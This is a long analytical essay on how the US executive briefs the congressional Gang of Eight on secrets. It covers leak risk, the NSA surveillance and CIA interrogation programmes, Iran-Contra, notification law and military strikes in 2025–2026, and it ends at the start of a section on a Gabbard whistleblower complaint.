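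Prosecutors investigated one senior committee aide more closely than the others because his records showed contact with the reporters at the relevant time. They obtained the contents of his emails, along with call and email records for accounts linked to his spouse. After interviewing him, they decided that he probably had not leaked the information. The department also obtained 40 orders forbidding phone and internet companies to reveal that it had asked for congressional records, and kept some of them in force for up to four years. It renewed one with the same stock wording after concluding that the aide was probably innocent.

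Prosecutors also sought records from executive branch employees and reporters and found no chargeable leaker there either, so the lack of charges against anyone in Congress doesn't show that the leaks came from elsewhere. The investigations do show how little can be learned from a long list of suspects and their phone records. They also give a cautious aide a good reason not to read a sensitive document, since anyone who has read it may become a suspect.

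James Wolfe was responsible for protecting the Senate intelligence committee's secrets as its director of security. Prosecutors obtained his records while investigating a *Washington Post* article about the surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, and found extensive contact with a national security journalist. In October 2018 he pleaded guilty to making a false statement to the FBI about his repeated contacts with reporters, but not to leaking. The inspector general left him out of the count of 43 because the FBI had investigated him separately.

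Wolfe's conviction is better evidence that he lied about talking to reporters than that congressional staff leak, although people often cite him as proof that they do. The lie is still worrying because he was a security director. His case provides little evidence about Gang of Eight briefings, because the prosecutors' long list of suspects shows that knowledge of the leaked material in Congress was not confined to eight members.

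### The Alice Huang briefing

The most recent example concerns Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips used for AI. US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, diverted restricted chips to China.

On Tuesday 24 November, officials from four agencies, including the CIA and the FBI, gave a highly classified briefing to staff of both intelligence committees and of the leaders of both chambers. The *New York Times* was the first to report what they said. The *Wall Street Journal* followed within a day, with an article that the Hindustan Times carried as *No Evidence China Orchestrated Jensen Huang’s Affair, Officials Brief Congress*. The officials apparently told the staff they had no evidence that Chinese intelligence directed Alice Huang to spy on the Nvidia chief, or that she had passed on anything significant. They described a man believed to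 be her husband as an asset of the Chinese ministry.

The *Journal* identified its sources only as "people familiar with the discussion", which covers both the officials who gave the briefing and the congressional staff who heard it. This leak is therefore weaker evidence against briefing staff than it appears.

Officials and congressional aides both had possible motives to leak. President Trump had intervened two days earlier to have Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Chinese intel may have surveilled Alice Huang amid affair with Nvidia CEO*, so an official might have wanted to show that the evidence of spying was weak. A congressional aide might have wanted the public to know that Alice Huang had been in touch with Chinese intelligence at all.

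One detail weakly suggests that the leak came from the executive branch. According to Deutscher (2026), in *US intelligence agencies reportedly brief Congress about Alice Huang*, the briefing reportedly left out the most sensitive information about Alice Huang. Somebody who had only listened to the briefing wouldn't normally know that, although the briefers may have told the staff that they were holding material back.

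Senior intelligence officials had already briefed the Gang of Eight on the same affair. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, spoke publicly about the briefing on 9 November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers briefed on Nvidia affair as security concerns mount* (2026). He said the case had raised "real concerns", but did not describe what the officials had told him.

The apparent contrast between eight leaders who kept a secret and a roomful of staff who did not is weak evidence that smaller briefings prevent leaks. Jeffries was still calling for "a full briefing" on Nvidia, so the eight may not have heard very much. Much of the story was also already public. The press had learned of a classified memo that Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and national security adviser, had drafted in the spring. The memo went to the Vice President, several cabinet members and senior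 White House staff. Both intelligence committees had asked for it but still did not have it on 24 November, so whoever first disclosed its existence probably knew of it through the executive branch.

Worry about leaks also helped keep House intelligence committee members out of a closed session with Jensen Huang on 1 December. They had expected to question him, but Rick Crawford, the committee's chairman, decided the day before that they would not take part, as Drozdiak and Birnbaum reported in *Nvidia CEO Huang to avoid intelligence panel scrutiny in Congress hearing*. Crawford said he would be "deeply concerned" if any member hinted at classified knowledge in an unclassified setting. This is a real danger, because a well-informed question can reveal what the questioner knows. But his decision left the questioning to four representatives chosen from other committees, without the members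 who had the most intelligence about the case.

### The arithmetic

The evidence can't settle how much the eight-member limit reduces leaks, so it helps to work out what would have to be true for the limit to prevent them.

Suppose each person who knows a secret has the same probability *p* of leaking it, and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. Each person keeps quiet with probability 1−*p*, so all *n* people keep quiet with probability (1−*p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is 1−(1−*p*)^*n*.

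Suppose *p*, the chance that any one reader leaks, is 1%. This figure and the other leak probabilities below are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. Under this assumption, briefing only the Gang of Eight lowers the chance of a leak to 7.7%, from 35.7% with 44 readers, which is roughly the members of both intelligence committees plus the four party leaders.

But other people always know the secret before Congress does. If 200 officials already know it, the chance of a leak is 86.6% before anyone tells a legislator. Telling 8 members raises it to 87.6%, and telling 44 raises it to 91.4%. The 36 additional members add less than 4 percentage points, compared with 28 when nobody else knew. They add less because a leak from Congress only makes a difference if all 200 officials have kept quiet, which happens 13.4% of the time.

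The legislators who settled the 1991 law expected the executive branch to limit access just as strictly among its own officials. That expectation mattered because briefing only eight members makes much more sense when ten officials know the secret than when 200 do.

The example of the 200 officials gives critics of restricted briefings only limited support, because the secret in it was probably going to leak anyway. The result changes if officials are more discreet, and it changes a lot if legislators are less discreet than officials.

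| Officials who already know | Chance that each official leaks | Chance that each legislator leaks | Leak risk before telling Congress | After telling 8 | After telling 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1% | 0% | 7.7% | 35.7% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 16.5% | 41.9% |
| 200 | 1% | 1% | 86.6% | 87.6% | 91.4% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 18.1% | 18.8% | 21.7% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 1% | 18.1% | 24.5% | 47.4% |

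The bottom row is the executive branch's best case. If legislators are ten times as likely to leak as officials, telling 44 of them instead of 8 nearly doubles the risk, even though 200 officials already know. An administration that sincerely believes legislators are that much more likely to leak has a reasonable argument for briefing fewer of them. Snider's histories give that belief little support, and officials leak too, as the dismissed appointees of the 1980s show, but no count of leaks by source rules it out.

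The people who already know about an AI finding would include the developer's employees as well as the government's testers. In the invented case of the model that attacks water-plant controllers, dozens of engineers might be working on the repair before any legislator heard of the problem.

The assumption that people leak independently is also doubtful. People often leak because they object to a policy, and if one reader finds a programme outrageous, others probably will too. Suppose nine programmes in ten give nobody a reason to leak, and in the tenth each reader has a 10% chance of leaking. Each reader's average chance of leaking is still 1%, but the chance of a leak, averaged over all ten programmes, is now 5.7% with 8 readers and 9.9% with 44. The additional 36 members add about 4 percentage points instead of 28, even with officials left out of the calculation, because the outrageous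 programme is quite likely to leak from a small group as well.

A member who is one of eight suspects has more reason to fear getting caught than one of 44, so *p*, the chance that a given member leaks, may rise as the group grows. The formula would then understate the benefit of a small group. This effect also weakens when 200 officials know the secret, because a leaker in Congress can hope that investigators will suspect one of the officials instead.

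The risk of a leak depends on how long members hold a secret as well as how many hold it. If the risk grows with every month that each member holds the secret, eight members holding it for a year create about as much exposure as 44 members holding it for a little over two months. So a short restriction can be worthwhile while an operation is under way, and the full committees can learn of it near the end at modest extra risk. The Congressional Research Service wrote that some people understood the 1980 law this way, as a means of giving the President extra security for a short period. The argument from leaks is much weaker once the operation is over, although the names of people who helped may remain dangerous to reveal for decades.

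### Why a clean record proves little

Nobody has publicly traced any of the leaks described above to a restricted Gang of Eight briefing, but that is not very strong evidence that the restriction works.

One reason is that the public does not know how many such briefings there have been. If there were ten, each with the 7.7% chance of a leak from the earlier example, there would be a 45% chance that none would leak. Ten briefings without a leak would therefore tell us little about whether the eight were more discreet than their colleagues.

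Some leaks may also have gone untraced. If a newspaper reports a covert action that the eight knew about, some officials knew about it too, and the article will rarely identify its source. The 2017 investigators could not prove who was responsible even with subpoenas and several years of work. If a legislator confided in a foreign diplomat or a lobbyist, the leak might never appear in the news.

Finally, the eight may have had little to leak. Members who hear a short oral briefing, without notes or an expert beside them, may come away with only a general idea of the operation. That would help keep the details out of the press, but only because the members never properly learned them.

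## What could briefed members do with what they heard?

Members who disliked what they heard in a restricted briefing could complain to the briefers or the White House. Congress's stronger powers, such as cutting off money or opening an investigation, mostly depend on votes from colleagues who had not been briefed.

Two programmes from George W. Bush's presidency show the problem well because so many documents about them are now public. They are the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance and the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects. A few congressional leaders heard about each programme early on. The rest of the Senate intelligence committee learned about the surveillance from the press, five months before they were briefed on it. They were briefed on interrogation the day the President publicly announced the programme.

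### Warrantless surveillance

On 4 October 2001, Bush authorised the NSA to intercept phone calls and internet messages inside the United States if it believed one end was abroad and someone from al-Qaeda or an allied group was involved. He also let it collect bulk records of who had phoned or emailed whom. The NSA did not seek approval from the court that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had created in 1978 to approve surveillance for intelligence purposes.

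Adler, Ekberg and colleagues (2014) give the fullest account of who in Congress knew in *Review of Senator John D. Rockefeller's Service*. They compiled it for Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia Democrat who became the Senate committee's vice chairman in January 2003. They take his side but cite hearings and official reports for many of their dates.

Officials first briefed the Gang of Four on 25 October 2001, three weeks after Bush's order. They briefed the four several more times by the end of 2002, once together with the two leaders of the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee. No other member of either intelligence committee heard about the programme in that time.

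At a public hearing in October 2002, Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, urged the two committees to ask their constituents where the line between security and liberty should be. Of the committees' 35 members, 31 did not know that the President had moved that line a year earlier.

Even the people closest to Rockefeller have given different dates for when he first learned of the programme. Adler and colleagues say officials briefed him in January 2003 and again on 17 July. But a 2005 statement from his office, reproduced in AMERICAblog's *Bush lied during his press conference* (2005), said he first learned of it on 17 July.

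After the July briefing, Rockefeller consulted the committee's senior Democratic aide, Christopher Mellon, without revealing its subject. He then wrote Vice President Dick Cheney a letter by hand. The journalist James Risen later reported that Rockefeller had told the White House a letter was coming, and that officials had replied that he must write it himself.

Rockefeller wrote to Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult staff or lawyers. He therefore felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". The briefing had also reminded him of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search huge databases for signs of terrorism. The Washington Times (2005) reported that he kept a copy of the letter in the committee's offices to record his concerns.

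Rockefeller's main complaint in the letter was that he had no way to tell whether he should call the programme illegal or ask Cheney to stop it, and he did neither. Cheney never replied, and nearly eight months passed before officials briefed the Senate committee's leaders on the programme again.

### The meeting of 10 March 2004

That next briefing took place because the administration's own lawyers had objected to part of the programme. Jack Goldsmith, who ran the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch its legal advice, had come to doubt the legality of that part. According to a draft report by the NSA's inspector general, which Edward Snowden later leaked, it was the bulk collection of email records. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify the programme while it included this collection. On the evening of 10 March 2004, White House officials visited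 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, in hospital, but he would not overrule Comey. Senior Justice Department officials prepared to resign.

Earlier the same day, the administration had briefed the whole Gang of Eight. Adler and colleagues describe this as the first briefing on the programme to include the party leaders, although Tom Daschle, the Senate Democratic leader, recalled briefings from 2002 onwards.

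Hayden decided the next day to continue the programme. One of his reasons, according to the leaked draft, was that the members he had briefed "were supportive of continuing the Program". Alberto Gonzales, who was White House counsel at the time, gave the Senate Judiciary Committee a similar account in 2007. Rockefeller and Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, denied agreeing to this, and Daschle said he did not remember the meeting. As of 2014 the government had released no official record of what anyone said there.

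Both sides may have been honest. An official who wants approval can easily think he has it when eight people listen to a frightening briefing and nobody tells him to stop. But the misunderstanding, if it was one, was serious because the administration was relying on the leaders' supposed support just when its own lawyers had withdrawn theirs.

The lawyers had more effect. On 19 March Bush withdrew the NSA's authority to collect internet records in bulk, and in July the Justice Department obtained the surveillance court's approval for a new version. Unlike the eight leaders, Goldsmith and Comey could read the legal opinions, take weeks to think about them, and threaten to resign.

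### After the press found out

The *New York Times* revealed the programme in December 2005. When Hayden learned the story was coming, he asked Rockefeller to tell the paper's editors that he supported the programme and feared publication would do harm, but Rockefeller did not do so.

The administration then cited the briefings as evidence that Congress had been involved. It counted more than a dozen, according to JURIST's *Democrats say they never approved NSA domestic spying program* (2005). Shrader's *Democrats say briefings on domestic wiretapping weren't approvals* (2005) quotes the White House press secretary as saying, "They were briefed and informed." Rockefeller checked with Hayden that his letter contained no classified information, and released it on 19 December. In the accompanying statement, he said the administration had never given members a chance "to either approve or disapprove"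 the programme.

Other Democrats gave similar accounts to Shrader. Daschle and his successor, Harry Reid, said officials had left out important details. Bob Graham, who had led the Senate committee in 2001, remembered hearing about changes to international surveillance but not about spying on people inside the United States. By then these politicians had good reason to remember hearing little. Rockefeller's letter is better evidence because he wrote it when it could not help him politically. Pelosi had also sent a classified letter raising concerns, according to her spokeswoman.

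Once the programme was public, members had more ways to act. In June 2006 Arlen Specter, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent Cheney a protest on committee letterhead, writing that he was doing so "to establish a public record" (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2006). Rockefeller's protest to Cheney three years earlier had stayed in the intelligence committee's offices.

Briefed members could act, but they did not always succeed. According to *Vice Chairman Rockefeller's Statement on the Senate Intelligence Committee's Failure to Vote* (Rockefeller, 2006), the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, used a procedural manoeuvre on 16 February 2006 to prevent a vote on investigating the programme. On 7 March the committee rejected the investigation and settled for a seven-member subcommittee. In May the administration gave every member of the committee some access.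 In September Rockefeller was still waiting for the presidential orders and legal opinions he had requested in February.

The administration let the committee see these opinions in October 2007, when the White House wanted a law to protect telephone companies from lawsuits over the programme. Rockefeller had argued publicly that the committee could not consider the request without reading them. By then the committee could openly withhold support that the White House needed.

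### Did the programme qualify?

The eight-member option covers only covert action, and the surveillance programme probably was not covert action. In a January 2006 memorandum, the Congressional Research Service concluded that if the programme counted as intelligence collection, briefing only a few leaders appeared to be inconsistent with the law.

Intercepting suspected terrorists' calls to learn what they are planning is about as clear a case of intelligence collection as there could be, and agencies must report collection to both full committees.

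The administration's best answer was the clause that lets agencies show "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. Officials could plausibly say that al-Qaeda would change its habits if it learned how the NSA was listening. This is a decent reason to withhold technical details, but it seems a much weaker reason to hide the whole programme from 31 of 35 members for four years.

The question mattered because some of the excluded senators also sat on the Judiciary Committee, which writes surveillance law. They would have seen at once that the President was bypassing the 1978 act, and would have understood why that was a problem without technical help.

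### The interrogation briefings

The CIA took custody of Abu Zubaydah, the first detainee in its programme, on 28 March 2002. The Senate committee asked about his interrogation that year, but nobody told it that officials were discussing harsher methods. On 1 August, Justice Department lawyers approved methods that included waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. The CIA began to use them, and briefed the first members of Congress about a month later.

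| Date | Members briefed | Problems with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September 2002 | Porter Goss and Nancy Pelosi, leaders of the House committee | The CIA deleted a legal objection from its record |
| 27 September 2002 | Bob Graham and Richard Shelby, leaders of the Senate committee | The CIA nearly copied its record of the House briefing; Graham does not recall hearing about waterboarding |
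| 4 February 2003 | Pat Roberts | Rockefeller was absent; a CIA list mentions a later briefing for him, with no date |
| 4 September 2003 | Roberts and Rockefeller, according to the CIA | Neither of the two staff directors listed as present recalls it |
| 15 July 2004 | Roberts and Rockefeller | The CIA's list names the wrong Democratic aide |
| 6 September 2006 | The whole Senate committee | None reported |

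The members' memories also conflict. According to emptywheel's blog post *Graham Corroborates Pelosi* (2009), Pelosi said the CIA had told her the methods were legal but not that it had already used them. Goss, who attended the same briefing, wrote in the *Washington Post* in 2009 that he was astonished by claims that members had not understood the CIA was going to use the techniques. Graham said his own briefing had not covered them at all. *Graham Corroborates Pelosi* suggests that the Senate leaders might have got a less detailed briefing than the House leaders, or that Pelosi was partly remembering things she learned later.

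Graham also denied that two of the briefings on the CIA's list had happened, according to emptywheel's *Senator Bob Graham* (2009). He said he had never been in a briefing with House members or compared notes with Pelosi. If they had compared notes in the autumn of 2002, they would quickly have found out whether the CIA was telling them the same thing.

The CIA's records of these briefings are not very good, so they are not clearly more reliable than politicians' memories. The Senate committee later spent five and a half years studying the programme, and its chairman announced the release of a 500-page summary in December 2014 (Feinstein, 2014, *Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Study*). The committee's staff found an internal CIA email noting that people at the House briefing had "questioned the legality of these techniques if other countries would use them". The CIA deleted this objection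 from its one-paragraph record, then used almost the same paragraph to describe the Senate briefing three weeks later.

Graham asked several times for more information. CIA officials discussed by email how to get "off the hook on the cheap", and had not answered him when he left the committee.

In its formal response to the study, the CIA (2013) denied that it had resisted oversight or deliberately misled Congress. It admitted to a limited number of inaccurate statements, which it said "never should have happened". The Black Vault's *CIA Reprocesses Detention Program Record Under FOIA* quoted a passage in which the CIA said it could not "vouch for every individual statement" made over the years. Some senators also rejected much of the study. One complained in the Congressional Record (2014) of a "disturbing number of factual and analytical errors", and argued that detainees who underwent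 the harsh methods had provided intelligence that helped stop terrorists.

The CIA has acknowledged making some inaccurate statements about the programme, though outsiders can't easily settle whether it meant to mislead anyone. The few members it briefed were in a poor position to catch the errors. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence could later check the claims against the CIA's interrogation records. Its *U.S. Senate report on CIA practices* found that 7 of the 39 detainees who underwent the harsh methods had produced no intelligence while in CIA custody.

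### A memo that one senator had and another wanted

In June 2004, the CIA gave Roberts and Rockefeller a critical report by its own inspector general, on the condition that they not share it with other members. The report included, as an attachment, the August 2002 legal opinion that had approved waterboarding and the other methods.

Carl Levin, a Democrat on the same committee, had repeatedly asked the administration for that opinion. At a July 2005 confirmation hearing that Rockefeller had to miss, Levin read out Rockefeller's statement asking for secret legal opinions on interrogation, then questioned the nominee about the August 2002 opinion. Levin did not know that Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, had received it a year earlier.

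Rockefeller did not consistently oppose the programme. Notes from the July 2004 briefing suggest that he and Roberts generally supported the CIA's interrogations but questioned whether the techniques worked. In March 2003, Rockefeller had told CNN that interrogators would be "very, very tough" with the newly captured Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. Defenders of the programme have cited the interview as a sign that he approved, but Adler and colleagues reply that he also said the treatment would be "proper". His doubts seem to have grown in 2004, after the committee's review of the false intelligence on Iraqi weapons made him more sceptical of the CIA.

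In 2005 Rockefeller tried to force an investigation. All seven Democrats on the committee asked Roberts for one in March, after the press had reported abuses by US interrogators. Rockefeller and Jane Harman, his House counterpart, took the request to Cheney, who opposed it. Rockefeller then tried to bring it to the Senate floor but could not get a vote. On 8 November the Senate voted 55 to 43 against an independent commission, and the next day the CIA destroyed its videotapes of two detainees' interrogations.

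Rockefeller had asked about videotaping that March, and his notes indicate that the CIA official briefing him concealed the tapes' existence. According to the CIA's list, the agency had mentioned them at the February 2003 briefing, which Mellon attended. If the list is right, the Democrats had once had the answer to Rockefeller's question, but it was held in Mellon's memory, and he was no longer their staff director by 2005.

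After the *Washington Post* reported on the CIA's secret prisons in November 2005, two Republicans on the committee, Olympia Snowe and Chuck Hagel, joined the Democrats in a 9–6 vote to demand a classified report on the prisons. The same majority voted that every committee member should at least receive a summary of each covert action, with enough detail to judge its legality and costs. Neither measure became law that year. But the votes are the best evidence that secrecy had been protecting the programme from Congress, since two senators from the President's own party voted for more oversight once they knew what to ask about.

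The whole Senate committee got its briefing in September 2006, too late to prevent much, because the CIA had finished interrogating most of the 39 detainees by early 2005.

### The narrow end of the funnel

The law professor Heidi Kitrosser calls arrangements like these "information funnels". In *Congressional Oversight of National Security Activities* (2008), she treats them as a compromise in which the executive branch shares a secret with a small group in Congress instead of with every member or no one. She wanted to improve the funnels and did not propose abolishing them.

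The funnel image is useful because it draws attention to what happens after the eight members are briefed. If they can pass a concern on to a committee that can hold a closed hearing or vote, Congress can use its powers to respond. Otherwise, Congress as an institution knows little more than before, although the executive can say that it told Congress.

This puts a briefed member in a bad position. Officials may later describe her as supportive if she says nothing, and if she objects, she has to trust them to write the objection down. She may also not know enough to object properly, since she has usually had no lawyer or engineer with her. Rockefeller's letter, which was in effect written to himself, was a sensible response, but it did much more to protect his reputation than anyone's privacy.

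A briefed member could also go public. The Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can still punish them. A member who isn't sure she has understood a programme would also be risking other people's safety.

### When private objections work

In December 2005, Roberts said that a senator has plenty of ways to influence the executive branch and that "feigning helplessness is not one of those tools," according to The Washington Times. He said that Rockefeller could have asked for action by the committee or for legislation.

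Roberts had a point, because Rockefeller's former aides describe no further written protest about the surveillance programme between the July 2003 letter and the press reports. But Rockefeller could not have asked the committee to act in 2003 without telling it what the programme was. When he did ask, in February 2006, Roberts prevented the vote.

Peter Hoekstra, the top Republican on the House committee, also thought the complaints were overdone. "This is nuts, this saying, 'I couldn't do anything,'" he told *The Hill* in 2009. He said he had complained to Bush at least once and got a policy changed. Belonging to the President's party presumably helped him. The Congressional Research Service, which reported his claim, did not identify the policy.

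The eight also have some influence over money. The CIA normally starts a covert action with money from a contingency reserve, which it can spend without Congress's approval. But Congress refills the reserve each year, and the leaders could urge the intelligence committees not to. The Congressional Research Service noted that the leaders would first have to tell the committees about the operation.

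Defenders of restricted briefings can also fairly cite Birch Bayh's 1980 point that a few informed members are better than none. Eight leaders can at least warn a President that a plan is foolish while there is still time to drop it.

The best-known example of this is Iraq's January 2005 election. *Time* reported in October 2004 that a secret presidential finding had proposed that the CIA covertly help candidates Washington favoured. Members of both parties raised questions when the finding reached Congress. Pelosi, by then the House minority leader, phoned Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, to complain forcefully. An official hinted to *Time* that the administration had scaled the plan back in response.

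Pelosi had advantages that Rockefeller lacked in July 2003. The election was still months away, so there was time to change the plan, and several members from both parties were uneasy about it. She also did not need an expert, because any experienced politician can judge whether it is wise to interfere secretly in an election that the United States is promoting as free. The surveillance programme had been running for almost two years when Rockefeller wrote his letter, and judging it required legal and technical knowledge. Many AI findings would also require expertise to judge, since few legislators could tell from a briefing whether a model's test results were alarming.

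Even this success is uncertain. Seymour Hersh reported in the *New Yorker* in July 2005 that the administration had gone ahead with a covert operation anyway, using retired CIA officers and money that Congress had not necessarily appropriated. The White House denied that it had covertly helped individual candidates. If Hersh was right, officials may have responded to Pelosi's objection by hiding the operation from her, while she thought she had persuaded them to scale it back.

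## What happens when the executive briefs only some of the eight, or none?

A President who leaves out some or all of the eight usually faces no legal penalty, but he may suffer political damage if the omission becomes public. The damage was greatest in the Iran-Contra affair, when the Reagan administration hid arms sales to Iran from Congress for more than a year.

### The order to tell nobody

In November 1985 the CIA provided air transport for a shipment of arms to Iran without a presidential finding. *The Barr/Cheney/Bush Turning Point for CIA Notifications to the Senate* (Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi, 2019) reports that the CIA's deputy director, John McMahon, discovered this days later. He ordered staff to draft a finding that could only approve what the agency had already done.

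President Reagan signed a new version of the finding on 17 January 1986. The Associated Press' *Text of Reagan ‘Finding’ That OKd Arms Sale* (1987) shows that he authorised arms for supposedly moderate Iranians, partly to win the release of American hostages in Beirut. He wrote that it was "essential to limit prior notice", almost the wording of the eight-member option, but he ordered the CIA director not to report the finding to Congress at all "until I otherwise direct".

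Congress found out after the story became public that November. The CIA director, William Casey, told angry legislators that he had been under orders. One person at the briefing thought Casey had probably demanded the order in writing to protect himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers Angry After Iran Briefing*.

Kurtz (1986) reported in *Congress Was Warned of Notification Law Leeway* that several members said Reagan had clearly broken the law, but that the law contained no penalty for a President who failed to notify Congress. Senator William Proxmire, who cast the only Senate vote against the 1980 act, had warned that it left a loophole that "really ends any kind of effective reporting requirement".

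### The executive's case

Charles Cooper, who ran the Justice Department office that gives the executive branch legal advice, set out the Reagan administration's argument in *The President’s Compliance with the “Timely Notification” Requirement of Section 501(b)* (1986). He argued that secret negotiations and intelligence operations are central to "the executive Power" that the Constitution gives the President. Congress could not take that power away by statute, he reasoned, so anyone interpreting an unclear statute should leave the President as much discretion as its words allow.

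Cooper concluded that the 1980 act's requirement of "timely" notice let the President wait until he judged that telling Congress would no longer endanger the operation, possibly until after it had ended.

It is easier to sympathise with the operational argument that a fixed deadline could fall at the most dangerous moment of an operation. Cooper also quoted John Jay, who wrote in *The Federalist* that some informants would trust the President, but not the Senate, to keep a secret. The Carter administration had at first told Congress nothing about getting six trapped Americans out of Iran. It's hard to object to that, since exposure could have led to their deaths.

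But Cooper's legal argument goes too far, because if the President alone decides when disclosure is safe, a long operation can stay hidden for years. Cooper relied heavily on *Curtiss-Wright*, a 1936 Supreme Court case about a President who had acted with Congress's permission, and he admitted in a footnote that others did not regard the Court's broad remarks about presidential power as binding. He also quoted Senator Walter Huddleston, who managed the 1980 bill, as saying that a President might claim constitutional authority to withhold advance notice, but not to withhold timely notice afterwards.

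Cooper acknowledged that he had written under "urgent time pressures" and had not tried to cover both sides. He was defending a decision Reagan had already made.

When Cooper testified to the Senate intelligence committee in 1987, the Republican senator William Cohen pointed out the practical flaw in his argument. Cohen asked how senators were to know "that it's a proper exercise of [the president's] exclusive powers" if nobody had told them about it.

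### What "timely" was left to mean

Reagan promised in August 1987 to notify Congress within 48 hours "in all but the most exceptional circumstances", but Cohen wanted a 48-hour limit written into law. McMahon supported Cohen, saying the committee "has to be a partner, particularly since it holds the purse strings". Reagan's officials opposed a fixed deadline, and two former CIA directors, Stansfield Turner and William Colby, opposed a similar House bill. The Senate passed Cohen's bill by 79 votes to 19 in March 1988, but the House never passed its version.

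In April 1989 Cohen told the White House that he would try to stop the CIA from spending its contingency reserve on any covert action without Congress's prior approval. He offered to drop the idea if the administration accepted that "timely" meant a few days and withdrew Cooper's opinion. The threat seems to have won him about half of what he wanted. In October President George H.W. Bush sent the Senate committee's leaders his qualified promise of notice within a few days, but William Barr, then a senior Justice Department lawyer, defended Cooper's opinion in a draft reply to Cohen.

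In 1990 Bush vetoed an intelligence bill that contained new rules on covert action. Prados and Jimenez-Bacardi attribute the veto to advice from Dick Cheney, the defence secretary, who saw a notification deadline as an attack on the President's powers. Bush's main stated reason, in *Memorandum of Disapproval for the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1990), was that the bill would have counted a "request" to a foreign government or private citizen to carry out a covert action as a covert action itself. During Iran-Contra, officials had asked foreign countries, chiefly Saudi Arabia, for cash to support the Nicaraguan rebels, so Congress had good reason to want such requests covered.

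The timing of notice was a secondary complaint in the memorandum, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. A document published by the National Security Archive shows that White House officials had worried courts or later administrations might give "considerable weight" to an explanatory report that defined "timely" as a few days.

Congress passed a revised bill in 1991. Conner explains in *Intelligence Oversight* that it included the first statutory definition of covert action, required presidential findings to be in writing and banned retroactive ones. The ban ruled out another finding like the one McMahon sought after the fact. But Congress dropped the language on requests and left "timely" undefined in the statute.

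Bush (1991), in *Statement on Signing the Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991*, said the act repeated the existing rule on timely notice "without substantive change". He also reserved authority to withhold information whose disclosure could significantly harm national security. If a later President stayed silent for ten months, as Reagan did after signing his finding, he would defy what Congress's negotiators thought the law meant, but his own lawyers could still tell him that he was obeying it.

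### Military attacks

Iran-Contra was a dispute about covert action, but the best-known disputes of 2025 and 2026 were mostly about open military attacks, which come under different rules.

Covert action law excludes "traditional military activities". No statute defines the term, but the Congressional Research Service quotes the explanation Congress's negotiators gave in 1991. They meant operations under a US military commander, connected with actual or expected hostilities, where the overall US role is apparent or will be acknowledged. An air raid that the President announces on television easily qualifies.

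The main law on such attacks, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, requires the President to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. He must then report in writing within 48 hours to the Speaker and the Senate's president pro tempore, a mostly ceremonial officer who is not one of the eight. Without Congress's approval, he must normally end the operation within 60 days.

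The resolution doesn't mention the Gang of Eight, so telling the eight about an attack beforehand is only a custom. This also applies to the US military's attacks on suspected drug boats in autumn 2025. A secret CIA operation supporting an open attack might still count as covert action.

| Attack | Told beforehand | Not told beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, June 2025 | Johnson, Thune and Schumer | Jeffries, Warner and Himes |
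| Capture of Nicolás Maduro, January 2026 | Nobody in Congress | All eight |
| Opening strikes of the war with Iran, February 2026 | Seven of the eight | One whom the administration could not reach |

The June 2025 strikes on Iran are the least clear case. CNN first reported that Chuck Schumer was told only after the strikes, then corrected its report, according to Ferris and Rimmer in *Trump administration briefed top Republicans before Iran strikes, but not some Democrats*. The White House said it had tried to reach Hakeem Jeffries beforehand. NewsNation's *White House says it tried reaching Dem leaders before Iran strike* noted that the statement did not mention Mark Warner or Jim Himes, the senior Democrats on the intelligence committees.

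Himes learned of the strikes on Twitter. He told CNN this was uncomfortable because "the whole premise here is that something changed" in the intelligence on Iran, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hakeem Jeffries says ‘Gang of Eight’ has yet to be briefed*. The administration had left out the two Democrats best placed to ask whether anything had changed. A phone call to Schumer was a poor substitute, since the leaders who were notified received "varying levels of detail", the CT Mirror reported.

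PolitiFact described telling only one party as a break with longstanding precedent. Doing so probably did not breach the notification statute, because the strikes were not covert action. If they had been, the President could not lawfully have chosen which of the eight to tell, because the statute names both parties' leaders.

Committee staff received a classified briefing the next day, but the administration postponed its briefings for the two full chambers until the following Thursday and Friday, according to Common Dreams (2025). In the meantime, a preliminary assessment of the damage to the Iranian sites leaked, and the administration reportedly decided to share less classified information with Congress. The leak can't explain why Himes and Warner heard nothing before the attack, because it happened afterward.

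In January 2026 the administration told nobody in Congress before US forces bombed Caracas and captured Venezuela's leader, Maduro. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said advance notice could have jeopardised the mission and risked US service members' lives. He briefed the eight two days after the operation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Rubio alerted Gang of Eight before Iran attack*.

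Eight weeks later, Rubio did give notice of a far larger attack, on Iran. Mediaite's *WH Says 'Gang of Eight' Was Notified Ahead of US-Israeli Strikes* reports that, according to the White House, he phoned all eight and reached seven. That notice makes it harder to argue that telling the eight is simply too dangerous. But a raid to seize one man depends on him staying where he is, so Rubio may have had a better reason not to tell Congress in January than in February.

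The calls did not settle whether the war was lawful. OPB's *Iran strikes were launched without approval from Congress, deeply dividing lawmakers* (2026) noted that the administration had notified the eight shortly before the attack but had no authorisation from Congress, which has the constitutional power to declare war. Telling eight members about a war a few hours early does not amount to getting approval for it, and gives them little chance to stop it.

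### The Gabbard complaint

The executive can also inform the eight late or only in part. It did both with a whistleblower's complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence.

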